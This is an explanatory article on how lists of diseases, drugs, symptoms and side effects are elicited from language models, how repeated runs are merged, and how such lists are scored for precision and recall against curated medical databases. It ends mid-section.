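# Lists of Diseases, Drugs, Symptoms and Side Effects Elicited from Language Models: How They Are Made, Checked and Used

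## What an elicited list is and what it replaces

An elicited list is a set of diseases, drugs, symptoms or side effects that a language model names from memory when prompted. Researchers use such lists where they would otherwise take the names from a medical database.

A research group that wants a small program to pick out disease names in doctors' notes needs many example sentences to train it. Privacy rules make real notes hard to get, so the group can have a large language model write the sentences. A model that gets the same request every time tends to mention the same few conditions, so the group puts a different disease into each request. It can get the several hundred disease names it needs from a database or from the model itself. *Knowledge-Infused Prompting* (2023) introduced ClinGen, a method for generating clinical training text that allows either source. ClinGen's developers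 sampled topics from a database or asked gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, an early-2023 version of the model behind ChatGPT, for 300 entities of each type.

Whether the shortcut is good depends on what the group wants from the list. Accuracy, completeness and usefulness each need separate evidence, because a list can have one without the others. All 300 names may be real diseases while whole branches of medicine are missing, and a list with gaps and a few mistakes may still improve the small program.

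### Two places to keep medical facts

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is, given the text so far. The probability it assigns to a whole text is the product of those steps:

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_N)=\prod_{t=1}^{N} p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

The software writes by picking a token according to these probabilities, appending it and repeating. Training adjusts the network's weights, often billions of numbers, until the predictions fit a very large body of text, and the weights come to reflect facts that recur in that text. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from those weights alone. An answer is closed-book if the prompt contains no retrieved text, and elicited lists are closed-book by definition. The model produces the 212th disease name the way it produces any other words, as a likely continuation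 of the prompt and the 211 names before it, rather than by reading from a stored table of diseases.

A curated resource is a database whose entries experts compiled or checked. The simplest kind is a controlled list of names. An ontology adds logical structure by giving each term an identifier and "is-a" links to broader terms, so software can work out that a patient with a focal seizure has a seizure. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between entities, such as a "treats" link from metformin to type 2 diabetes. Researchers usually write such a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object.

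The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), from the US National Library of Medicine (NLM), pools many medical vocabularies and gives each concept one identifier. The May 2026 release holds about 3.53 million concepts from 195 vocabularies, according to NLM's *UMLS 2026AA Release Available* (2026). *FEDRR* gives the example of "Hypertension" and "High blood pressure", which share an identifier. Mapping free-text names to identifiers so that synonyms count once is called normalisation. The UMLS is a compendium and "not an ontology per se", as *A Neuro-ontology for the neurological examination* puts it. Mondo (often written MONDO) is an ontology, but it covers only diseases. Its curators reconciled 21 disease resources into more than 22,000 human disease concepts (Vasilevsky, Toro and colleagues, *Mondo*, 2025).

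The resources that Mondo incorporates include Orphanet, a European reference database of rare diseases, and Online Mendelian Inheritance in Man (OMIM), a catalogue of genetic disorders and the genes behind them. *Rare-disease data standards* notes that Orphanet's disease classification is available as an ontology, while OMIM is a controlled list with explanatory text. The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) is a standard vocabulary of the abnormal signs and symptoms of disease. Its curators have used it to record the features of more than 8,100 rare diseases, according to *The Human Phenotype Ontology in 2024* (Gargano, Matentzoglu and colleagues, 2023).

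For drugs, the official source in the United States is the FDA drug label, the prescribing document that the Food and Drug Administration approves for each medicine. It lists the approved uses, known adverse reactions and contraindications (circumstances in which a patient should not take the drug). SIDER, the Side Effect Resource, is a table that its makers built by running text-mining software over drug labels (*Uncover the Underlying Mechanism of Drug-Induced Myopathy by Using Systems Biology Approaches*). Version 4 pairs 1,430 drugs with 5,880 side effects in 140,064 combinations (Kuhn, Letunic and colleagues, 2015, *The SIDER database of drugs and side effects*).

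PrimeKG and iBKH are knowledge graphs that combine such sources. *Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine* (Chandak, Huang and Zitnik, 2023) presents PrimeKG, which was built from 20 resources and describes 17,080 diseases with about four million links, including links between diseases and the drugs that treat them or should be avoided. ClinGen's developers sampled from the integrative biomedical knowledge hub (iBKH), which they chose for its broad coverage.

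### Open lists and conditional lists

An open list, such as the answer to "Name 300 diseases", implies only that each item $x$ is a disease. A conditional list, such as the answer to "Name the symptoms of Marfan syndrome", also implies that a relation holds for each item, in this case the triple (Marfan syndrome, has symptom, $x$).

An open list may contain items of the wrong type, such as "chest pain" among the diseases, or names of conditions that do not exist. It may also include the same disease under different names, so a 300-line list with both "hypertension" and "high blood pressure" contains at most 299 diseases. Its coverage may be narrow, with forty cancers and almost no parasitic diseases. One name can also refer to two diseases. Vasilevsky and colleagues note that "Hoffman syndrome" is an exact synonym of one disease in Orphanet and of a different one in OMIM. A database user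 can tell the two apart by their identifiers, but a reader of an elicited list has only the name.

Conditional lists have all of these problems and can also contain false relations, in which the disease and the symptom are both real but patients with the disease do not have the symptom. Checking each name against the HPO will not catch the mistake, because each name passes. Conditional lists can now be elicited on a large scale. Groza, Marcello and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic assessment of large language models’ knowledge of rare diseases*, prompted six models for the core features and causal genes of all 10,892 diseases in Orphanet, one disease at a time.

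### Where the idea came from

Querying a model as if it were a database goes back to Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*. They took facts in triple form, turned each into a sentence with a blank ("Dante was born in ___"), and had several models rank about 21,000 candidate words for the blank. They saw the same advantages that users of elicited lists would name today. Nobody has to design a database schema or annotate data, and the possible questions are not limited to a fixed set.

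Their best model was BERT-large, a Google model with 340 million parameters, and its results depended heavily on the kind of relation. It ranked the right word first 74.5% of the time for one-to-one relations, such as countries and their capitals, but 24.3% of the time for many-to-many relations. The one-to-one figure deserves some caution because it comes from only two relations and 937 facts. The many-to-many figure comes from 16 relations and 13,096 facts, and it is only slightly better than the 21.95% scored by a baseline that ignored the subject of the sentence and always offered the relation's most frequent answers. Symptoms and side effects are many-to-many relations. For example, a disease has many symptoms, and a symptom occurs in many diseases.

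BERT-large is tiny by current standards and its percentages are of historical interest, but the kind of mistake it made still matters for anyone checking a list. Its wrong answers were generally of the right type. For a composer born in Florence, its top prediction was Rome. A reader can't tell that such an answer is false just by looking at it, and the same is true of the false relations in a conditional list.

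The test could not measure completeness, because no model ever had to produce the full set of right answers. Petroni and colleagues allowed only single-token answers, which rules out most disease names. Where a blank had several right answers, they scored one at a time and removed the other known ones from the ranking.

Later researchers tried to collect the full set. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) note that a fixed benchmark reveals nothing outside the questions its designers thought of. They instead study crawls, in which the researcher asks a model for everything it can state about one subject, takes the new names in the answer as further subjects, and repeats. They report that an earlier crawl extracted 101 million triples from GPT-4o-mini for $3,500. An elicited medical list is smaller in scope and usually comes from one request for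 one type of thing.

### What the shortcut saves

Eliciting a list also saves paperwork. A UMLS licence is free, but NLM's *How to License and Access the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) Data* sets out conditions. NLM issues licences only to individuals and sends its approval within five business days of reviewing a request. Licence holders must report on their use every January, and those who miss the deadline lose access. The owners of the component vocabularies may also restrict redistribution or charge for uses that the licence does not cover.

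Prompting a model also avoids the data engineering that databases require. The full UMLS release takes up about 35 gigabytes. To build PrimeKG, Chandak and colleagues had to download each source separately, parse its file format and reconcile disease names that followed no common convention. A prompt is easy to adapt to a new type of entity. Someone who needs side effects instead of diseases changes a word, and someone who needs "complaints as patients phrase them to a pharmacist" can ask for those, although probably no database has such a table.

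Asking a model for a plain list of disease names saves less work than it might seem. Mondo is open-source, and Chandak and colleagues downloaded it as a single text file from a public URL. NLM now offers ready-made UMLS subsets that need no installation. The case for asking a model is stronger when the entity type is unusual or the facts are spread across many incompatible files.

### What the user gives up

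A curated entry has provenance, a record of where it came from. Mondo's concepts, for example, have attributed links to their sources, so a user can follow one to Orphanet or OMIM and read the entry there. A name in an elicited list has no provenance. A user can ask the model for a reference, but a closed-book model generates the reference from the same weights as the name, so it needs checking just as much.

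An elicited list also lacks the version history of a database. NLM numbers its releases and keeps history files, back to 2004, of the concepts it has dropped. The total rose by some 40,000 between the 2025AB release, which NLM put at 3.49 million concepts, and 2026AA, but anyone who cites a release number identifies exactly which set they used. A model may return different lists for the same prompt. Giordano and Razniewski ran identical crawls ten times on each of three topics with GPT-4.1-mini at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of shared names by the number of distinct names in either run. The average was 0.33 for ancient Babylon, 0.41 for a television comedy and 0.51 for the German stock index. None of these topics is medical, and a crawl feeds its own output back in, so small differences grow; a single request for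 300 diseases may well repeat better. More worryingly, the Babylon runs agreed least on rare items, for which one would most like a database. Overlap was 0.51 for the best-known quarter of the names and 0.22 for names too obscure to appear in Wikidata, a large public knowledge base. Saving the output preserves the list but gives no principled way to update it.

The user also gives up a known scope. Each curated resource has a stated purpose and a finite set of entries, so a user can find out what it leaves out, even though the resources sometimes differ wildly in what they include. Chandak and colleagues found 192 subtypes of autism in the UMLS, 37 in Mondo and 6 entries in Orphanet, while clinical research has identified three subtypes. The total number of diseases also varies between resources. *Disease coverage of human genome-wide association studies and pharmaceutical research and development*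 counted 11,158 terms in the Human Disease Ontology in 2022, about half of Mondo's present figure.

Three hundred elicited diseases amount to less than 1.4% of the human diseases in Mondo, and no stated rule determines which diseases are included. This may not matter to a group that only wants varied sentences, as long as the names are well spread. But the names may lean towards familiar diseases, since Petroni and colleagues found that BERT-large did better on answers that occurred more often in its training text.

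### Why a good exam score does not settle it

Language models do well on medical examinations, but this doesn't show that they can list the symptoms of a disease. Most of these examinations are multiple-choice, with questions that describe a patient and offer a handful of answers. The model only has to pick the right one, whereas to write a list it has to produce every item without being shown any options. The examinations also don't penalize a model for items it would have left out of a list.

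A model can answer an exam question about a disease correctly and still list only a small share of the disease's features. Suppose a disease has 20 recorded features, about the average in Orphanet's annotations, and an exam question depends on the three most characteristic ones. A model that can produce those three and two others gets full marks on the question. Its list contains 5 of the 20 features, so its list recall, the share of the reference's items that it contains, is 25%.

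Groza and colleagues found a similar gap in models from a generation that already had strong exam results. They measured the overlap between each model's list of features and the curated list the same way as in the Babylon comparison, and the median was below 0.10 for all six models. For two lists of 20 features each, that means fewer than four in common. The measure is strict, because a slightly broader term counts as a miss. The two commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did considerably better when related terms received partial credit. Much stronger models have since replaced them, and a newer model may produce far fuller lists, but its exam score would not be evidence of that either.

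## Writing the prompt and deciding when to stop

ClinGen's developers used a two-sentence prompt to make their lists. They told gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 to suppose that it was a clinician collecting a set of diseases, and asked it to "list 300 entities about" them. They repeated the prompt for drugs, symptoms and side effects, changing only the entity type. Anyone eliciting a list has to decide on the role, entity type and number, along with a few other things that this prompt doesn't specify.

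### Role, entity type and number

The role probably affects vocabulary most. A model answering as a clinician is likely to write "myocardial infarction", while one answering as a patient is likely to write "heart attack". The better choice depends on the text the names will go into. ClinGen was tested without topics and without writing styles, but those tests don't isolate the effect of the role.

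The entity type needs more careful wording. "Entities about diseases" could include pathogens, organs and blood tests, and "drugs" leaves open whether the model should give brand names, generic names or whole classes such as statins. *GraphDx* (2026), a diagnostic system with a knowledge graph written by a language model, used stricter wording. It asked for a "short, canonical, self-explanatory term" and ruled out extra adjectives and explanations. A user can also name what to leave out, for example "diseases, not symptoms". The lists will still overlap somewhat, because some terms, such as "nausea", name both a symptom and a side effect.

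The number given in the prompt strongly affects how many items the model returns. The best evidence comes from GPTKB, the crawl that extracted 101 million triples from GPT-4o-mini. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found that without guidance, the number of facts the model returned differed too little between famous subjects such as Einstein and obscure ones. They therefore told it to expect 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and perhaps 5 or 10 for others. The answers then clustered at two sizes, with 860,000 subjects at 10 facts and 66,000 at 50. Both numbers were in the prompt, so the model was probably matching them rather than listing every fact it could.

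If a request for 300 diseases works the same way, the model will pad the list when it can reliably name only 250, and stop at 300 when it could name more. Permission to stop early is easy to add to the prompt. Hu and colleagues told the model to return an empty list for any subject it had no information about, and about half of the 5.8 million names they submitted returned one. For a medical list, the equivalent instruction is "Up to 300, and stop when you are no longer sure."

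A user can also ask the model for confidence scores. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write encyclopedia articles from memory and tried several prompts on 500 of them. In one version, the model first wrote a fact sheet and then attached a confidence score to every name it linked to, and the software discarded names below 0.75. The share of claims supported by outside evidence rose from 89.5% to 93.7%. Saeed and Razniewski judged that this didn't justify spending a third more across a million articles, but the extra cost for a single list would be trivial.

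### One long answer or several short ones

A model that writes 300 names in one answer can avoid repeats because the earlier names are part of the text it is continuing. With separate requests, it no longer has the names from earlier answers. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, asked nine models for 50 human diseases at a time, 3,000 times each, and matched the answers to the 11,872 diseases in the Human Disease Ontology. They requested 150,000 names from GPT-3.5 Turbo and got 523 different diseases. Names missing from the ontology did not count, so the true variety was somewhat greater, but most of the output must have repeated the same common conditions.

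*Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026), which deals with lists drawn from a supplied text, argues that a model writing freely misses some items and repeats others, even with no limit on length, because it has no criterion for judging whether its list is complete. The paper proposes having an ordinary program control the enumeration and call the model for one small piece at a time.

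For a medical list, that means splitting the request by organ system for diseases or by class for drugs. Asking for 20 diseases in each of 15 organ systems gives 300 names and keeps cancers from crowding out everything else. The user can take the headings from a published classification and still leave the names to the model. Equal quotas give a small specialty as many places as cardiology, so the user has to decide whether the data should have that balance. Diseases that fall under several headings will also appear more than once, such as lupus, which affects the skin, joints and kidneys. None of these studies compares split and unsplit requests for medical names, so the case for splitting rests on this reasoning and on the repetition that Li and colleagues saw.

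Another option is to paste the names obtained so far into the next request and ask only for new ones. Hu and colleagues rejected this for GPTKB because a prompt cannot hold millions of names, but three hundred disease names fit easily. The model may still return a variant of an excluded name, such as "arterial hypertension" after "hypertension", so the user should count new items only after normalisation.

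Temperature looks like the obvious way to get more variety. The model gives each candidate token a raw score $z_i$, and the software divides the scores by the temperature $T$ before it turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two candidates have probabilities of 90% and 10% at $T=1$, the less likely one falls to about 1% at $T=0.5$ and rises to 25% at $T=2$. Raising the temperature therefore makes rare diseases more likely to appear, but also wrong continuations. It may also have less effect than users expect, since Li and colleagues still got heavy repetition at temperature 1. The ClinGen paper reports a temperature of 1.0 for writing the synthetic sentences but none for the lists, so nobody can repeat the lists under known settings.

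People who run models on their own machines can also change the sampling rules to prevent loops, in which the model keeps writing the same passage. The usual method penalizes any token that has already occurred. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) found that these penalties suppress loops only when they are strong enough to damage formatting and fluency. Their alternative, DRY, penalizes repeated sequences instead of single tokens, and roughly halved the loop rate in models with 70 and 120 billion parameters.

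All such rules are hard to apply to medical lists, which repeat text legitimately. Hundreds of names contain "syndrome" or "carcinoma", and a structured answer repeats the same field labels for every item. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) includes ten tasks in which the model had to copy the same note several times. With the default settings, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 37.8% for a Qwen model and 24.8% for a Llama model. Under DRY, both models scored zero on every task, and their later copies contained extra spaces that avoided an exact match. For a list of a few hundred names, it is safer to leave these rules off and delete duplicates afterwards.

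### Asking about one disease at a time

In conditional elicitation, the model gets a separate request for each disease on a list. In GraphDx, it receives one disease name and returns one structured record. For each feature of the disease, the model gives a name, a category (symptom, test result, risk factor or other), a grade for how common the feature is among patients, and the tests that would reveal it. The top grade means that almost all patients have the feature, written in the prompt as $P(F\mid D)\approx 1$, where $F$ is the feature and $D$ the disease. The developers warn the model not to confuse this frequency with severity.

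Because the user chooses the diseases in this design, only the completeness of each disease's list of features is uncertain. Asking for a fixed number of features is a poor idea, since one disease may have four recorded features and another forty.

Models make many mistakes even when the lists are short. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested 34 models on 9,045 questions, each with a correct answer of 3 to 10 items. The best model without extended reasoning had an F1 score below 37%. Extended reasoning improved factual accuracy in every model that offered it, so it is worth switching on. The questions covered topics such as sport, film and politics, and the question writers deliberately favoured recent facts, which makes the test harder than a question about a well-known disease. The results may be a fairer guide to how models handle rare diseases.

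Every model did worse when the question also asked for details of each item, partly because there was more to get wrong. It may still help to ask for the names first and for grades or categories in a second request.

Scores rose sharply when Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran put the relevant Wikipedia page into the prompt. A user who has such pages can therefore have the model extract facts from them instead of eliciting facts from its memory. *Beyond Traditional Diagnostics* describes a disease-prediction system, KPI, that takes this approach. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built its graph by prompting a model disease by disease, and the result looks much like an elicited graph. But because models make confident mistakes, they included a description of the disease from a trusted source in the prompt, and the model only had to turn it into triples. GraphDx's prompt can also include a reference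 text, but it lets the model go beyond that text. A graph built this way is closed-book only where the developers left the text out.

KPI's method of merging near-synonyms would also suit elicited lists. Zhao and colleagues converted every name into an embedding, a list of numbers that places phrases with similar meanings close together, and merged names whose similarity exceeded a threshold. They gave each group its most common wording, so "leads to" and "results in" could both become "causes".

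### Letting each answer supply the next question

The crawls described earlier are a recursive kind of elicitation that doesn't require a list of subjects. Hu and colleagues began GPTKB with a single name, the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and had GPT-4o-mini pick out the named entities in its own answers, such as MIT, to use as the next subjects. They stopped after ten rounds, with triples for 2.9 million entities, although the crawl had not run out of subjects.

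The filter for named entities was essential because early crawls kept expanding into translations and other facts about words. Duplicates were the other major problem, and the finished graph still contains "The Elbe River", "River Elbe", "Elbe River", "river Elbe" and "Elbe" as five separate subjects. Saeed and Razniewski cleaned their crawl more thoroughly by standardising spelling, using the model to drop generic terms such as "engineer", and comparing embeddings to catch synonyms. The last step removed about a third of the names left after the first two.

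Hu and colleagues checked 1,000 entities and 1,000 triples against web search results, with a second model as judge. They verified 74% of the entities but only 31% of the triples. Another 61% of the triples were plausible but unconfirmed, and 7% were false. The model was evidently much better at naming things that exist than at stating how they are related, which is a bad sign for conditional lists. Larger models did better in a comparison on about 20,000 entities, with 38% of triples verified for GPT-4o-mini, 69% for Llama 3.1 70B and 78% for GPT-4o.

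Two kinds of error in GPTKB could also occur in medical lists. The model invented members of numbered series, such as "Agent 71" and "Agent 72", and it could extend the numbered subtypes of many genetic diseases in the same way. It also tended to state relations in only one direction. Of 318,000 triples that named someone's spouse, only 8,000 had a matching triple in the other direction. A model asked for the symptoms of a disease may therefore omit one that it would have linked to the disease if asked which diseases cause that symptom. Asking in both directions takes more queries, but it can recover some of these links.

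### Running the same crawl again

GPTKB was a single run that its makers cut off, so it could not show whether a crawl ends by itself or whether a second run would give the same result. Giordano and Razniewski answered both questions by repeating crawls on single topics. They did ten identical runs on each topic, and also reran the Babylon crawl changing only the starting entity, the language, the temperature or the model each time.

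All 30 of the basic runs ended by themselves within about three hours. Other models behaved very differently on the Babylon topic:

| Model | Runs that ended by themselves | Average time | Average number of names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 of 10 | 3 hours | 1,670 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 of 2 | 1 hour | 960 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 of 2 | 1 hour | 737 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0 of 2 | 96 hours | 440,000 |
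| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 2 | 96 hours | 190,000 |
| Teuken 7B Instruct | 0 of 2 | 96 hours | 5,199 |

Most of what the runaway crawls produced was invented or irrelevant. Llama 4 Scout listed made-up Wikidata-style identifiers, such as "Q768509", as Babylonian entities. It also included Iraq's central bank, founded in 1947. Teuken kept adding the syllable "mu" to a royal name, and each addition counted as a new entity. When Giordano and Razniewski prompted GPT-4.1-mini in Italian, German or French, the runs never finished because the model kept producing slightly longer versions of names it had already given, such as "Elam's government" and then "Elam's government during the Babylonian period". The Spanish and Russian runs finished, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference.

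The ten basic runs on each topic produced similar numbers of names, with a standard deviation of 12% of the mean for Babylon, 13% for the stock index and 18% for the comedy. The names varied much more, with the average overlaps of 0.33 to 0.51 mentioned earlier. Some of this variation was only in wording. If near-identical phrases count as the same, about 58% of the names in one Babylon run had a match in another, and 69% did for the stock index. But much of the variation was in content. The model gave between 14 and 40 facts about Hammurabi, and eight of the ten runs had nothing on the Celestial Bull.

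Changing the starting entity had almost no effect on the overlap, and raising the temperature from 0 to 1 only lowered it from 0.33 to 0.32. The number of names varied widely with language, from 412 in Turkish to 11,759 in Italian, where Giordano and Razniewski stopped the run.

Not all of this applies to a medical list. Giordano and Razniewski found that names appeared in one run and not the next mainly because a link was missing earlier in the crawl, and a single request for 300 diseases has no such links. The request also specifies a number, so endless crawling is a concern only when someone repeats a prompt until the model returns nothing new.

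A test by Hu and colleagues is closer to the medical case. They asked GPT-4o-mini for facts about Vannevar Bush 100 times, with no crawl. One group of 52 answers had about 21 facts each, and another group of 32 had about 38 each. Within the first group, the average overlap was 0.67. The answers were much more consistent than the crawls, but a user who asked once still could not have known whether the answer was short or long.

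Repeated runs probably agree less on obscure names in medicine too, since nothing about this pattern is specific to Babylon. Common diseases should appear in every run and rare ones only in some. A stable list size doesn't show that the contents are stable either, because two lists of 300 diseases may share only half their names.

### Merging several runs

Repeated runs are useful if the user combines them. Giordano and Razniewski took three sets of three Babylon runs and kept only the names that appeared in all three runs of a set. This left 564 to 689 names per set, well under half of a typical single run. The merged lists were more alike than single runs, with the share of names that had a close match rising from 58% to 75%. For the versions they published, they used a looser rule and kept every triple that appeared in at least three of the ten runs.

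These rules favour stability, and the price is rare items. Suppose that a disease appears in any one run with probability $p$, independently of the other runs. The chance that it appears in at least one of $k$ runs, and the chance that it appears in all of them, are

$$P(\text{at least one})=1-(1-p)^k,\qquad P(\text{all})=p^k$$

A common disease that appears in a single run with probability $p=0.9$ has a 73% chance of appearing in all three runs. For a rare disease with $p=0.2$, the chance is below 1%. Keeping diseases that appear in at least three of ten runs retains the rare one about 32% of the time, and keeping every disease that appears in any of the ten runs retains it 89% of the time.

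Keeping every item from every run also keeps every one-off mistake, so it makes sense only if somebody checks the names afterwards. For open lists of diseases or drugs, a program can do most of that checking against a database, and keeping everything is then the better choice. False relations in a conditional list are harder to catch, which favours a stricter rule for keeping items. In either case, the user should record how many runs produced each item, to help decide which items to check first.

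A triple that recurs across runs can still be false, because a model that has learned a mistake will repeat it in every run. Giordano and Razniewski did not test whether their triples were true. Agreement between different models is better evidence of truth than recurrence within one model.

### Knowing when to stop

If the prompt doesn't fix the number of names, the user needs another way to decide when to stop. The simplest is to count the new names from each request. The standard statistical tool for this is the Good–Turing estimate, which ecologists use to judge how many species they have yet to see. If the model has given $n$ names, counting repeats, and $n_1$ diseases have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next name is new is roughly $n_1/n$. After 20 requests for 50 diseases each, with 30 diseases seen only once, that chance is about 30 in 1,000, so the next 50 names should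 include one or two new diseases. The estimate is rough because it treats the names as independent draws, and a model rarely repeats a name within one answer.

Li and colleagues went further and estimated how many new diseases would appear if they continued for 100 times as long. Their estimator is a weighted sum of $n_s$, the number of diseases seen exactly $s$ times:

$$\widehat{N}_{\text{unseen}}(t)=\sum_{s=1}^{k}h_s n_s,\qquad h_s=-(-t)^s\,P\!\left(\mathrm{Bin}\!\left(k,\tfrac{1}{t+1}\right)\ge s\right)$$

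Here $t$ is how many times longer the questioning would go on, $\mathrm{Bin}$ is a binomial random variable, and $k$ is a cut-off that Li and colleagues chose from 6, 8 and 10 by cross-validation. With $t=100$ and $k=6$, each disease seen once adds about 6 to the estimate, each seen twice subtracts about 14, and each seen three times adds about 19, so small changes in the counts can change the estimate substantially.

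| Model | Different diseases seen | Estimated total, including unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,374 | 3,002 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 763 | 763 |
| GPT-4o | 589 | 1,096 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 523 | 706 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 213 | 686 |

The estimated total probably describes how many diseases a model would list for one prompt, and some models answer the same prompt much more narrowly than others. Li and colleagues interpret the total as the amount of knowledge in the model, which is hard to believe because a Llama model with 3 billion parameters would then contain knowledge of nearly three times as many diseases as GPT-4o. If the total applies only to the prompt, Qwen's 763 out of 763 means that this wording would produce no new names, though a question about tropical infections or inherited skin disorders still might.

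When a single prompt produces few new names, that is therefore a reason to change the prompt. It is better to stop once requests under several different headings, with the earlier names excluded, return almost no new names after normalisation. A group that only needs varied training sentences can stop much sooner.

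## Scoring a list against a curated reference

The user can compare a finished list with a curated resource to find out how accurate and complete the list is. The user has to choose the reference first, because the identifiers come from it. The remaining steps are to map every name to an identifier, merge duplicates and synonyms, remove items of the wrong type, compute the scores and check a sample by hand.

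### From names to identifiers

Differences in wording can hide agreement between a list and its reference, as they can between repeated crawls. In an example from Giordano and Razniewski, "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk" refer to the same thing, but a program that compares names letter by letter treats them as different.

Most of the work with disease names is merging synonyms. MEDIC, a vocabulary that combines OMIM with the disease terms in NLM's Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), has an average of 5.72 names per disease, according to *DNorm*. Its names are rarely ambiguous, with each referring to an average of 1.01 diseases. Names also vary in ways that no synonym table covers, such as plurals, extra words and changes of word order. Ferré and Langlais (2023), in *An analysis of entity normalization evaluation biases in specialized domains*, cite a dataset about bacteria in which 60%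 of the names differed from every label of the concept they referred to.

Some names don't map to exactly one identifier. "Breast or ovarian cancer" needs two, so normalisation can lengthen a list as well as shorten it. Other names have no match, and the user should keep these in a separate group because each could be either invented or a real disease missing from the vocabulary.

A synonym table can also merge terms that should stay separate. Vasilevsky and colleagues label each of Mondo's more than 110,000 synonyms as exact, narrow, broad or related, and only the exact ones are safe for merging. Merging on a broad synonym replaces a specific disease with the family it belongs to.

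Software can do the mapping, but its matches need checking. Groza and colleagues used a text-matching program to propose HPO terms for the features that their models listed. Three small language models then voted on each match, and the researchers kept only the unanimous ones. They reviewed the results for 500 diseases by hand and found that 2.5% of the matches were wrong. Any score computed afterwards includes those mistakes. Ferré and Langlais add that researchers usually write their own scoring code and probably don't all use the same function, so small differences between published scores may mean nothing.

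A "diseases" category can contain entries that are not diseases. *The Human Phenotype Ontology* reports a manual review of the disease branch of MeSH, in which only 3,145 of the 4,620 entries it then had were judged to be specific diseases. The rest included broad groups such as "brain diseases", animal diseases such as bovine brucellosis, and "cadaver".

### An open list of 300 diseases

Suppose that a model returns 300 "diseases" and the user sorts them as follows (the numbers are invented):

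| Result of the check | Lines |
|---|---|
| Exact duplicate of an earlier line | 12 |
| Synonym of an earlier line | 21 |
| Not a disease | 9 |
| No match in the vocabulary | 3 |
| Distinct disease with a match | 255 |

Let $L$ be the set of distinct items in the list and $R$ the set of items in the reference. List precision, which is the share of listed items that are correct, and list recall are then

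$$\text{precision}=\frac{|L\cap R|}{|L|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|L\cap R|}{|R|}$$

Removing the 33 duplicates and synonyms leaves 267 distinct items, so precision is 255/267, or 95.5%, rising to 96.6% if the three unmatched names turn out to be real diseases. Dividing 255 by all 300 lines instead gives 85%, the share of the output that was usable. Both measures are legitimate, but a reader needs to know which one a paper reports.

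Recall depends almost entirely on the size of the reference. *LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) used a version of Mondo without its broadest categories, which left 11,788 diseases. The list's recall against that vocabulary is 255/11,788, or 2.2%. Even a perfect list of 300 diseases would reach only 2.5%, so the low score reflects the number of diseases requested and is very weak evidence about the model.

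### Recall against what the task needs

A more useful reference contains only the diseases involved in the downstream task. For a program that finds disease names in research abstracts, one candidate is the NCBI disease corpus, a standard test collection in which human annotators marked every disease name. It has 793 abstracts with 6,892 mentions of 790 diseases, according to *Mapping Phenotypic Information in Heterogeneous Textual Sources to a Domain-Specific Terminological Resource*.

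Suppose that 150 of the 255 valid diseases occur in the corpus. Counted by name, recall is 150/790, or 19%. But some diseases come up far more often than others. If those 150 account for 4,135 of the mentions, recall by mention is 60%. In general, with $m_d$ for the number of times disease $d$ occurs,

$$\text{recall by mention}=\frac{\sum_{d\in L\cap R} m_d}{\sum_{d\in R} m_d}$$

Counting all mentions and counting distinct terms can also lead to different conclusions about which areas of medicine a list should cover. *Automatic concept recognition using the Human Phenotype Ontology* reports that, in a set of abstracts annotated with HPO terms, abnormalities of the skeletal system made up 15.6% of all annotations but 25.9% of the distinct terms. Abnormalities of the nervous system ranked first by mentions, at 30.4%, but second by distinct terms.

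Recall by mention is the better guide if the program will mostly be used on common diseases, while recall by name matters more if missing a rare disease would be a serious error. Anyone who plans to revise the list after seeing its score should compute that score on the corpus's 593 training abstracts. Revising the list based on its score on the test abstracts would fit it to the test answers and inflate the final score.

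### A conditional list of ten symptoms

For a conditional list, the reference is the set of features recorded for one disease. Suppose a model lists 10 symptoms, the reference has 15 (the median in Orphanet's annotations), and 4 appear in both. Precision is 4/10, or 0.40, and recall is 4/15, or 0.27.

Researchers often combine the two into one number. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, and the Jaccard index is the overlap measure from the earlier comparisons of repeated runs:

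$$F_1=\frac{2\,|L\cap R|}{|L|+|R|},\qquad J=\frac{|L\cap R|}{|L\cup R|}$$

Here $F_1$ is 8/25, or 0.32. The two sets have 10 + 15 − 4 = 21 distinct symptoms, so $J$ is 4/21, or 0.19. Either number can be calculated from the other, since $J=F_1/(2-F_1)$. A paper that reports $F_1$ will therefore seem to have better results than one that reports the Jaccard index for the same lists.

Neither number shows whether a list's main problem is false symptoms or missing ones. A model that names only 4 symptoms, all correct, for a disease with 21 also has a Jaccard index of 0.19, but its list needs missing symptoms added, while the first list needs false ones removed. Precision and recall show this difference, so they are worth reporting even when a paper's main result is a single number.

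A significance test adds little, because even a poor list can pass it. Groza and colleagues tested whether each overlap was larger than expected by chance, using the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement. If a vocabulary has $N$ terms, the expected overlap by chance is $|L|\,|R|/N$. For 10 listed symptoms, 15 recorded ones and 10,000 possible terms, that is 0.015, and the probability of sharing at least one symptom by chance is about 1.5%. A list with only one correct symptom out of ten is therefore significant at the usual 5% level.

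### Broader and narrower terms

Suppose that one of the six unmatched symptoms in the list is "seizure" and that the reference has "focal seizure". Exact matching counts "seizure" as an error and "focal seizure" as an omission, so a single difference in wording lowers both scores.

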